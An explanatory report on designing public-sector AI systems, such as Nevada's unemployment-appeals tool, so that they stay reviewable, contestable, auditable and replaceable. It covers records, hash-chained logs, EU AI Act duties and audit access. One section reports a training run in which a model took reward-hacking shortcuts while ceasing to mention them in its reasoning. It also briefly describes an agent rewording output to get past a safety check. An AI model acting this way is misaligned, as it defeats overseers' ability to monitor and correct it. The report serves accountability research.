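# Designing large AI systems to stay open to review, challenge and replacement

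## What it means for a large AI system to stay open to challenge, and why this gets harder

Governments, banks and hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and which patient a doctor sees first. Such a system stays open to challenge if outsiders can examine what it did, the people it affects can dispute the result, and the organisation running it can stop or replace it. These abilities depend on different arrangements, and a system can allow one without the others. They also tend to weaken over time, because an organisation that relies on a system slowly adapts its work to it.

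Nevada's unemployment agency is a small example. A worker who disagrees with the agency's decision on a benefit claim can appeal. A referee employed by the state then holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In August 2024 the state approved a contract with Google for an AI tool that does part of the referee's job. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool reviews the hearing material, checks the relevant law and produces a ruling, which the referee must sign off. The project costs $2.6 million in total. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, reports that the agency has started using the tool and that claimants cannot opt out.

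Suppose the tool drafts a ruling against a warehouse worker based on the wrong statute, and the referee signs it. (In testing, the tool sometimes referred to an incorrect Nevada law; the agency's director says his staff have fixed this.) Reviewing the decision means establishing which documents the tool read, which law it applied and what the referee changed. Review alone doesn't help the worker. To challenge the decision, the worker takes it to a body with the power to overturn it. The worker may well win without anyone learning that the tool caused the error, since a judge can decide the case afresh, and the tool will continue to draft rulings. Replacing the tool means the agency stops using it and still issues decisions within 30 days, with referees writing them or with another company's product. Review requires records, challenge requires a legal route, and replacement requires spare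 staff, money and usable data.

### Five properties

Accountability is the broadest of the terms. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens described it in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In Nevada the agency is an actor and the state legislature is one of its forums. Two senators have publicly criticised the project, partly over the lack of consent from claimants, and the agency's director has defended it. The prospect of consequences is weak. Senator Dina Neal's bill to expand state oversight of AI failed in 2025, though she plans to reintroduce it. Google is even harder to hold to account, because its contract is with the agency and not with the people whose appeals its software reads. Neal asked, "where does the Nevada citizen fit inside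 of that relationship?"

Accountability is a relationship between people or organisations. The other four terms describe a system and its surroundings, and they determine how much a forum can use to hold someone to account.

A system is reviewable if someone can reconstruct and assess its past decisions from the records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces this idea to Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues, for whom it meant rigorous documentation and access to logs, the automatic, time-stamped records of what a system received, did and produced. A system is auditable if an independent party can test it against a stated standard. The paper treats reviewability as part of auditability, but a system can have one without the other. An auditor can learn how often the Nevada tool errs by running a thousand old appeals through it. But if the agency has not recorded which version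 of the tool handled the warehouse worker's appeal and which documents it read, the auditor cannot find out why that worker lost. A bank, by contrast, might have a complete record of every loan decision but a supplier whose contract forbids outside testing. A system can be reviewable or auditable even if no one can explain the inner workings of its model, though such explanations help an auditor.

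Nevada's contract required a 90 per cent success rate, meaning that state workers had to judge nine out of ten of the tool's decisions correct. This is a useful test against a stated standard, but it is not independent, because the agency that bought the tool also judges it. At exactly 90 per cent, referees would still have to catch about 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals, though the agency wants the true rate to be somewhat higher.

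Contestability means that people can dispute a system's decisions, or the rules behind them, through a channel able to change them. Decisions and rules need separate attention. The Nevada worker can dispute a ruling, and the agency's director expects some rulings to end up in court, but the worker cannot refuse the tool and, according to the opinion column, may not know that the agency uses it. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement went to court to challenge an entire automated vetting system. The government has used it since 2020 to vet applicants for a hardship payment called the Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the vetting unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed, so the system's future remains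 unsettled.

Replaceability is the ability to swap or remove a system, at a bearable cost and in a known time, while the function it performs continues. It usually depends on a fallback, meaning the people, procedure or simpler system that takes over when the AI system stops. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) uses the term "retained option value" for the practical room to change course that remains after an organisation has committed itself. Tran distinguishes this from the power to order a change by imagining two hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can order the suspension of a system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the second, moving to a different system would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint.

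Tran treats a tested export of the data, a funded continuity plan and staff who still know the work as good evidence that an organisation can leave a system. A list of other vendors or a termination clause in the contract is weaker evidence. By this standard, many organisations that believe they could switch suppliers have shown only that they are allowed to do so.

### The Collingridge dilemma

An agency could in principle secure all of this before it switches a system on. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston in England, explained why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms, because the harms appear only with wide use. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult, and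 time-consuming". This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

Nevada's agency had also planned to use AI for invoicing, but dropped the project after concluding that it was not delivering the promised benefits. This was easy to do because nothing yet depended on the tool. Staff tested the appeals tool on old cases and found that it sometimes missed information in the documents and cited the wrong law. Such tests can reveal these faults, but not how referees will behave after two years of signing drafts that are mostly right. Senator Skip Daly raised this concern: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who examined the contract and security documents, thought the Google platform itself was secure but also worried that reviewers would trust it too much.

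A trial in Colorado suggests that an organisation can learn quite a lot in advance if it tries hard. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied the part of unemployment claims where an official has to ask the worker and the former employer follow-up questions. With the US Department of Labor and Colorado's labour department, they built a tool from language models that suggests topics for follow-up and then drafts the questions. They tested it on real past cases in a randomised trial, comparing questions from officials with the tool, officials without it and the model alone.

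In the trial, officials who used the tool did no better in quality or speed than those who worked unaided, although the tool may have reduced the variation between officials. Without that comparison, an agency might reasonably have bought the tool, either because officials rated it highly or because its questions were much better than those in the agency's historical records. The problem of information is therefore partly a matter of effort, because an agency using a control group can learn early what it would otherwise learn late or never. But Magesh and colleagues conclude that even a careful test environment cannot anticipate everything about real use, and they favour introducing such tools in stages over a single decision to adopt or reject them.

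Collingridge proposed a similar remedy. He assumed that people would make mistakes, and advised them to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. He did not ask society to hold a technology back until its makers had proved it harmless. His advice meant moving in small steps, keeping designs flexible and spreading decisions among many people. For a benefits tool, this might mean starting with one office, having people still decide a share of cases without it, and signing a short contract.

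One difficulty is that flexibility costs money every year, while the failure it guards against may never come. Tran concedes that spare staff, compatible interfaces and rehearsed migrations can reduce efficiency in the short term, and that no organisation can remove every dependency. Another difficulty is that the harm from a mistake can fall on people outside the agency. Even if the agency corrects an error in three months at trivial expense, a claimant may already have lost their home. "Cheap to correct" therefore has to take into account the losses of the affected person, meaning anyone about whom the system decides or helps to decide. Agencies do not normally budget for those losses.

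### How a system becomes hard to remove

The historian Thomas P. Hughes called the later stage of this process technological momentum. In his account, society shapes a technology while it is young. As the technology matures into a large system with its own firms, professions and routines, it increasingly shapes society in return and becomes hard to steer. Hughes was arguing against both the view that technology drives history by itself and the view that society always stays in charge. Because momentum builds over time, people have more influence over it when they act early.

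Momentum in AI systems has several ordinary causes. One is that the staff who used to do the work leave, and the organisation stops training successors. Replacing them is slow. Magesh and colleagues mention a California unemployment official who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years in the job.

Other software comes to depend on the system too. A payment program, a letter generator and a case-tracking database may all need its output in a particular form, so removing it breaks programs whose owners had no say in choosing it. Tran lists the work involved in moving an essential service off its cloud provider: rewriting applications for a different interface, transferring large datasets, replacing the services that handle identity and monitoring, rebuilding whatever the organisation had adapted for its own use, and retraining staff.

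Data can make an organisation dependent on a supplier in a less visible way, when years of case records are in a format that only that supplier's product reads properly. Contracts often address data security but not this problem. Nevada, for instance, controls the encryption keys, and the platform keeps the data within the continental United States. Those terms protect confidentiality but do not by themselves make the records usable in another company's system. For privacy and security, Colorado's trial used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, in a computing environment that the agency controlled. This arrangement also leaves an agency with less to negotiate if it wants to try a different model.

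The last cause, and the hardest to see, is that a system's outputs gradually become the standard by which people judge it. Nevada could test its tool against old appeals because human referees had decided them. Some years from now, the tool will have drafted the decisions in most old appeals. A rival product tested on them will look wrong wherever it differs from the present tool, even where it is better. The Colorado result likewise depended on officials who could still do the job unaided, and an agency that has none left cannot repeat the experiment. This entrenchment is arguably worse than a high switching cost, because it removes the evidence that would justify switching.

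An organisation may depend on a system because it works, so dependence is not in itself a sign of failure. The need for systems that work can be pressing. During the pandemic, for example, the share of US unemployment payments that went out on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent. Dependence becomes a problem when it turns into lock-in, where leaving a system or supplier costs so much that poor performance no longer leads to a change.

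### Finding out where the systems are

All of this depends on people knowing that an agency is using AI, and for what. In October 2026 a British member of parliament, Ben Spencer, asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, how many referrals had proved justified, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, the British legal term for traits such as race, sex and disability. The department gave none of these figures in its answer, which appears in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It said that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation.

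Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review under Universal Credit, a national benefit, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true, since reviewing whether a claim is accurate is different from investigating fraud. But a claimant who read only the parliamentary answer could easily conclude that AI had no part in deciding whose claim is reviewed. Any measure of how far AI has entered public administration depends heavily on whether it includes tools that sort and flag cases for a human to decide.

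### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives organisations duties according to their role and the risk of the use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a ministry, bank or hospital, uses a system under its own authority. The roles can overlap, so an agency that commissions a tool and launches it under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer.

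Of the systems the Act permits, those with "high-risk" uses carry the heaviest duties. These uses fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in eight broad areas described in the European Commission's *High-risk use cases in certain sensitive areas*, one of which is essential services, including public benefits and consumer credit. The second is AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation, provide for logging and give deployers adequate information.

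An AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler, which is close to what Nevada has bought. Another system flags benefit applications for possible fraud or error, and then a human takes over. The Commission counts this as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension before anyone makes a decision. Tools that translate an application or summarise a medical report can be exempt from the high-risk duties if they do nothing more and, for summaries, if the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding.

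These duties do not yet apply. Lawmakers had set 2 August 2026 as the date for stand-alone systems, but in July 2026 they postponed it through an amending law known as the digital omnibus, saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the current timetable.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
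| Stand-alone system in one of the eight areas (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| System built into a regulated product (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market or in service before the relevant date, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Other system already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly |

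Other parts of the Act already apply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), national market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In practice, each authority can use these powers once its member state has set it up.

The regulation's treatment of existing systems affects how entrenched they become. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 can keep using it without the high-risk duties ever applying, as long as the design stays essentially the same. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so the provider can also keep selling the same design. The full set of duties applies if the provider substantially redesigns the system, or if the bank replaces it with one that comes to market after the deadline. A fair argument for the exemption is that companies should not have to rebuild a lawful product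 because the rules changed after they sold it. But it makes replacing a system legally more burdensome than keeping it, and the regulation sets no end date for private deployers.

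## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Suppose that a year after the hearing, a lawyer for the Nevada warehouse worker asks why the tool cited the wrong statute. The signed ruling shows only that it did. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, set out what other records an organisation would have to keep. Their approach comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision usually examines how it was made rather than whether the outcome was right. It asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, avoided any appearance of bias, and made the decision personally instead of handing it to someone else. A judge can check these things without knowing what the official was thinking, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can likewise check most of them without understanding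 how a model works internally.

Cobbe and colleagues' framework follows a system through four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Technical documentation tends to omit the first and last. Commissioning covers why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it foresaw and what it agreed with the supplier, so board minutes and tender documents count as records too. Often these things go unrecorded only because the staff involved never thought to write them down, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

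For a single decision, the records come down to about eight items.

| Item | In the Nevada appeal | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | The task the agency approved, and its authority to use a tool for it | Whether the tool was doing an authorised job |
| Model version | The exact version, since a product name can cover several | Whether a later update removed the fault |
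| Instructions | The standing text from the agency and supplier that tells the model how to draft | Whether the agency itself pointed the model to the wrong law |
| Input data and retrieved documents | The hearing evidence and the text of each statute the tool looked up | Whether the tool misread the right statute or read the wrong one |
| Settings | The degree of randomness, the length limits and the search filters | Whether the software cut off part of a long file |
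| Tool calls | Each search or database query, with its result, including failures | Whether a search failed and the tool drafted the ruling anyway |
| Output | The draft as the tool produced it | What the referee changed |
| Human action | The referee's edits, reasons, time spent and signature | Whether the referee made the decision or only approved it |

Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can make a problem appear to lie in the wrong place. If the agency logs everything about the model and nothing about the referee, an investigator will probably blame the model, even if the referee deleted a correct citation.

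### Running the same case twice

If an agency saves storage by keeping only the inputs, it often can't reproduce a language model's output by running the case again after someone complains. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely token. At a temperature of zero, it always takes the most probable one.

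Even then, two runs can differ, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A supplier's servers process requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the chips add numbers. If two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two drafts of a ruling then diverge.

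Larger differences arise when the supplier updates the model behind an unchanged product name, or when someone amends the database of statutes. The agency therefore has to store the output itself. If it also keeps the model version and settings, an investigator can run the worker's case a hundred times and count how often the wrong statute appears. That would show whether the error was a rare accident or a fault that probably affected other people.

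### A log that reveals tampering

A log is weak evidence if its owner can secretly edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry's fingerprint is calculated from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

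In a toy version of the mechanism, each entry has a number that stands for its content. Its fingerprint is the previous fingerprint multiplied by 7, plus the entry's number, reduced to the remainder after division by 97. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint counts as zero. Suppose someone changes the second entry to show a different statute, which changes its number from 45 to 46.

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
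|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool opens the appeal file | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Tool retrieves a statute | 45, changed to 46 | 32 | 33 |
| 3. Tool drafts the ruling | 30 | 60 | 67 |
| 4. Referee signs | 8 | 40 | 89 |

If the forger doesn't change the stored fingerprints, the second entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the forger corrects that fingerprint, the third entry no longer matches, because its fingerprint was calculated from the second's old one, 32. To make the log consistent, the forger must recalculate every fingerprint from the second entry to the end, which changes the last one from 40 to 89.

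The forgery can be detected only if someone else knows that the last fingerprint should be 40. An agency that holds the whole chain can rebuild it, so it should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with a court, an auditor or another outside body. A digital signature also helps if the person who might alter the log does not control the signing key. Neither measure shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything it did.

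### Showing which rule an agency used without revealing it

Sometimes an agency has a good reason to keep a rule secret. If a tax authority published how it selects returns, it would help people evade inspection. But secrecy also allows the authority to apply one rule to most people and another to someone it dislikes. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues wanted agencies to be able to prove "procedural regularity", which includes applying the same rule to everyone and fixing it before seeing whom it would affect.

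The first tool is a cryptographic commitment. The authority takes its rule, adds a long random number and publishes the fingerprint of the two together. Outsiders learn nothing about the rule, and the random number stops them from guessing possible rules and checking each one against the fingerprint. If a judge later orders the authority to hand over the rule and the number, the judge can recalculate the fingerprint, which would not match the published one if the authority had substituted a different rule.

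The authority can also use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a taxpayer that the rule it committed to, applied to the taxpayer's data, produced the stated result, without revealing the rule. Roughly, the authority rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The checker then tests random combinations of the equations. If any value is false, the test will almost certainly fail, but the answers reveal nothing about the values.

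This is practical for a short rule. But a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, and proving them takes far more computation than doing them. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). An agency with 30 days to decide an appeal could accept that delay. But many commercial models are much larger, case files can be long, and proving time rises with both. For now, it is usually cheaper to commit to the model's version and let a trusted auditor rerun a sample of cases. Either way, the agency proves only that it used the stated rule or model, which may itself be unlawful or inaccurate.

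### Records of what agents do

An AI agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools, needs a fuller record than a system that drafts one document. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records and emails a customer, who complains the next day that the email disclosed private information. The paper identifies five things an investigator needs, and defines "auditability" as a system leaving enough trustworthy evidence to provide them.

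The first is action recoverability, which requires the log to record each action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry showing that the agent queried a database is of little use without the query or the answer. The second is lifecycle coverage, which requires the log to record the context of each action as well. If a safety check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewords it, and a manager approves the second version, a log of only completed actions would show just the email that was sent. An investigator could not tell whether that email was routine or an attempt to get round the check.

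Policy checkability means that the log contains enough to determine whether the agent broke a rule. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information the log never stores, such as whether a manager gave approval, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it has. Before designing the log, an organisation should therefore list the rules it may later have to check. The remaining two dimensions are responsibility attribution, which traces an action back through other agents and tools to whoever started it, and evidence integrity, which the hash chain supports.

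The researchers group the available methods by when each is used. "Detect" methods inspect the code before launch, "enforce" methods intercept each action as the agent attempts it, and "recover" methods reconstruct events afterwards. All three sets of measurements come from tools that the researchers or their collaborators built.

- **Detect:** A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security faults, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the logs.
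- **Enforce:** A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.
- **Recover:** Another method hides a statistical signal in the text that each agent writes. With no ordinary logs, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21 and 24 per cent.

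The enforcement result is the most useful because it weakens the excuse that good logs would slow agents down. It does not cover storage or the staff who read the records. Aegis often identifies only the last agent in a chain. The recovery method works only if someone built the signal in beforehand, and accuracy of about a fifth is far too low to assign blame. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown all five dimensions working together on one deployed system.

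### What the AI Act requires

In practice, records are often poor. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as optional and time-consuming, partly because they work on several projects at once. The EU AI Act will make some records compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying risks or substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The article prescribes specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. These must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The article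 has no such list for a benefits tool, and reconstructing an individual decision is not one of the three purposes, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that omits the text of the statutes the tool retrieved.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a deployer keeps its logs only for the minimum period, an investigator in the second year can read how the provider designed the system but not what the system did in a particular case. A sensible deployer would keep decision records at least until the deadline for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

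### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They generate this reasoning in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the stated reasons produced the answer. A stored copy of the reasoning therefore may not explain the decision.

Training can widen the gap. In October 2026 Google disclosed that, in one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

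Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. If those signs track the real number, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, while the number openly discussed in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, open discussion stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

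This was one small experiment on a model under training pressure, not a model deciding benefit claims. But the concern is wider, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An agency should still keep the model's written reasoning, because it can give an investigator a lead. If the reasoning mentions a statute, the investigator can remove that statute from the input, run the case many times and see whether the result changes. Courts are similarly careful with officials' reasons. Cobbe and colleagues note that these can offer insight into a decision, but judges mostly assess the process behind it.

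### The Post Office Horizon case

The best-known British example of misplaced trust in computer records involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that used no AI. Fujitsu made the system, and sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches under contract, did their accounts on it. From 1999 Horizon showed shortfalls in many branches, and the Post Office pursued the sub-postmasters for the missing money. Horizon's failures appear to have led to more than 700 prosecutions for crimes such as theft and false accounting (Biles, *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*, 2025). Faults in the software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people (SCL, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, 2025).

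In December 2019, in a case led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, the High Court in London found that Horizon had contained bugs capable of creating false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that might have explained a shortfall, but sub-postmasters could not see it. They therefore had no reliable record of where the figure came from. A hash chain could have exposed later alterations to the accounts, but it would also have preserved any false figures that bugs had produced.

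English law made this imbalance worse. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common law presumption under which courts assume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not. A defendant may need the supplier's error records to rebut it. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, criticised it as impractical.

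The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025 and closed the call on 15 April. Keir Starmer's government, which issued the call, has since left office. The government website still lists the call as a "closed call for evidence", its usual label when no outcome has been published. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) tracks separate recommendations from the public inquiry into the scandal.

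Returning to the 1984 rule would not solve the problem for AI. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both the old rule and the present presumption are outdated, because police and courts now use systems whose outputs are probabilities. A language model can work exactly as its makers intended and still produce a false statement, so showing that the computer worked properly is weak evidence that its output is true. Under a better rule, the party relying on the output would have to provide the decision record and evidence of how often such outputs are wrong.

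### Privacy and trade secrets

Full logs also create risks. An appeal file may contain medical details, earnings and accusations by a former employer, and each extra copy gives a thief or a curious official another chance to read it. A log of how long each referee spends on a draft can also be used to monitor staff. Cobbe and colleagues oppose recording everything, partly for these reasons and partly because a huge, badly organised record can make the important facts hard to find. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to use them.

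Some technical measures reduce the conflict. The log can hold a reference to the appeal file instead of a second copy, along with a fingerprint that shows whether anyone has changed the file. If the fingerprint includes a random number, as in a cryptographic commitment, an outsider cannot work out the contents by guessing. The agency can later delete the file and the random number without breaking the hash chain, which needs only the fingerprint. But after deletion nobody can reconstruct the decision, so the agency has to choose when to delete. Waiting longer helps people who discover an error late, but it also exposes everyone's data for longer. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit.

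Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than suppliers tend to suggest. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it. Half of the eight items in a decision record belong to the agency or the claimant: the purpose, the evidence, the draft and what the referee did with it. The supplier may have a real interest in protecting the model's parameters and some of its instructions. It can let an auditor examine those in confidence, and the log can identify them by a version number or a commitment. An agency needs to put this in the contract, because a supplier has little reason to agree to it once a dispute has begun.

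## Independent audits and what they can establish

Good records can show why one warehouse worker lost an appeal, but finding out whether the tool makes more errors for some groups of workers than for others requires testing the whole system. Outsiders have more reason to believe the result if the tester is independent.

### The steps of an audit

An auditor of software that scores job applicants first needs a standard specific enough to test. "The tool should be fair" is too vague, so someone has to turn a law or policy into criteria that the tool can meet or fail. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does this for New York City's law on hiring tools. The law requires only statistics, but the framework also covers governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that a purely mathematical view of bias misses some of the harm.

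The auditor then settles which version of the tool to examine, for which jobs, and over what period. A finding that is correct for the part examined can still mislead readers about the rest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an "abstraction error". A company might submit its best-behaved product and leave out a riskier version that only its staff use. Or it might change the filters and instructions around a model after the audit, which changes how the model behaves. If, after the audit, the retailer raises the score that applicants need, the report no longer describes the system in use.

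Next the auditor negotiates access and runs the tests. Writing down the questions and measures beforehand helps, since an auditor who chooses them afterwards can pick the flattering ones. The finding should state how confident the auditor is and what the audit left out. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as happens in financial auditing.

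Many audit schemes neglect the last two steps, which are publishing the findings and requiring someone to act on them. A published number changes little unless someone has to respond to it by a deadline and someone else checks the response. Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, and lapse when one of them changes.

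### Internal, commissioned and adversarial audits

In an internal audit, a company's own staff check its system. They know the system well and can fix faults before launch. But companies rarely publish the results, and outsiders do not find such audits credible, as Verma and colleagues point out. The EU AI Act nevertheless relies on them heavily. Article 43 lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring and benefits tools, assess their own compliance. Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly review some biometric systems.

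In a commissioned audit, the company hires an outside firm. The firm can see things the public can't, but the company usually has a say in the scope, the timing and what becomes public.

Adversarial auditors work without the company's consent. The best-known example is an audit of COMPAS, a conventional statistical tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of defendants in a Florida county, then checked who was later charged with a new crime. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims can be true, because when two groups reoffend at different rates,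 an imperfect tool generally cannot give them both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing. The dispute was therefore about which of these standards should apply.

A company cannot suppress an audit of this kind, but the auditors can use only the information available to outsiders. ProPublica, for example, never saw the formula behind the scores.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that what an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see. With "black-box" access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to show that a fault exists. The retailer's auditor, for example, could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name and compare the scores. But queries alone don't reveal whether a fault lies in the model or in a filter around it. And a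 developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the fault.

"White-box" access lets an auditor inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it. The auditor can then calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards failure, which is usually much faster than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to check whether it still has an ability the developer tried to remove. Intermediate forms of access, called "grey-box", include seeing the probability the model gives to each possible output.

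Casper and colleagues compare black-box and white-box audits using the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect examples of its answers and judge whether they look like pandering. A white-box auditor can also train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal state. If the program fails, that is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. Success is inconclusive, because a model may hold information that it does not use. The same method would work for testing whether a hiring tool takes applicants' sex into account. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect and that nobody can yet analyse a large model thoroughly.

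"Outside-the-box" access means access to documents, source code, training data and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues also include interviews with staff, which can reveal whether people follow the written policy. This material is most useful for finding the causes of a problem. If the retailer's tool gives women low scores, its training data may show that it learned from past hiring decisions in which managers preferred men. Internal test results also show what the company already knew.

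*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because black-box tests work on any type of model, carry less risk of leaks and provide evidence about the actual system instead of a description of it. The paper concludes that this access is the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that it is often not enough. Auditors can query a tool to find out whether it scores men higher than women, but they need more than queries to explain why or to argue that a rare and dangerous failure is absent.

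Miles Brundage and colleagues have since made access part of a scheme of four "AI Assurance Levels" for companies that develop the most advanced models. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

| Level | Access and duration | Rough cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions and a few internal documents, over weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
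| 2. Moderate | Some model internals, extensive documents and staff interviews, over several months | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | All models, training data and major decisions, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
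| 4. Very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

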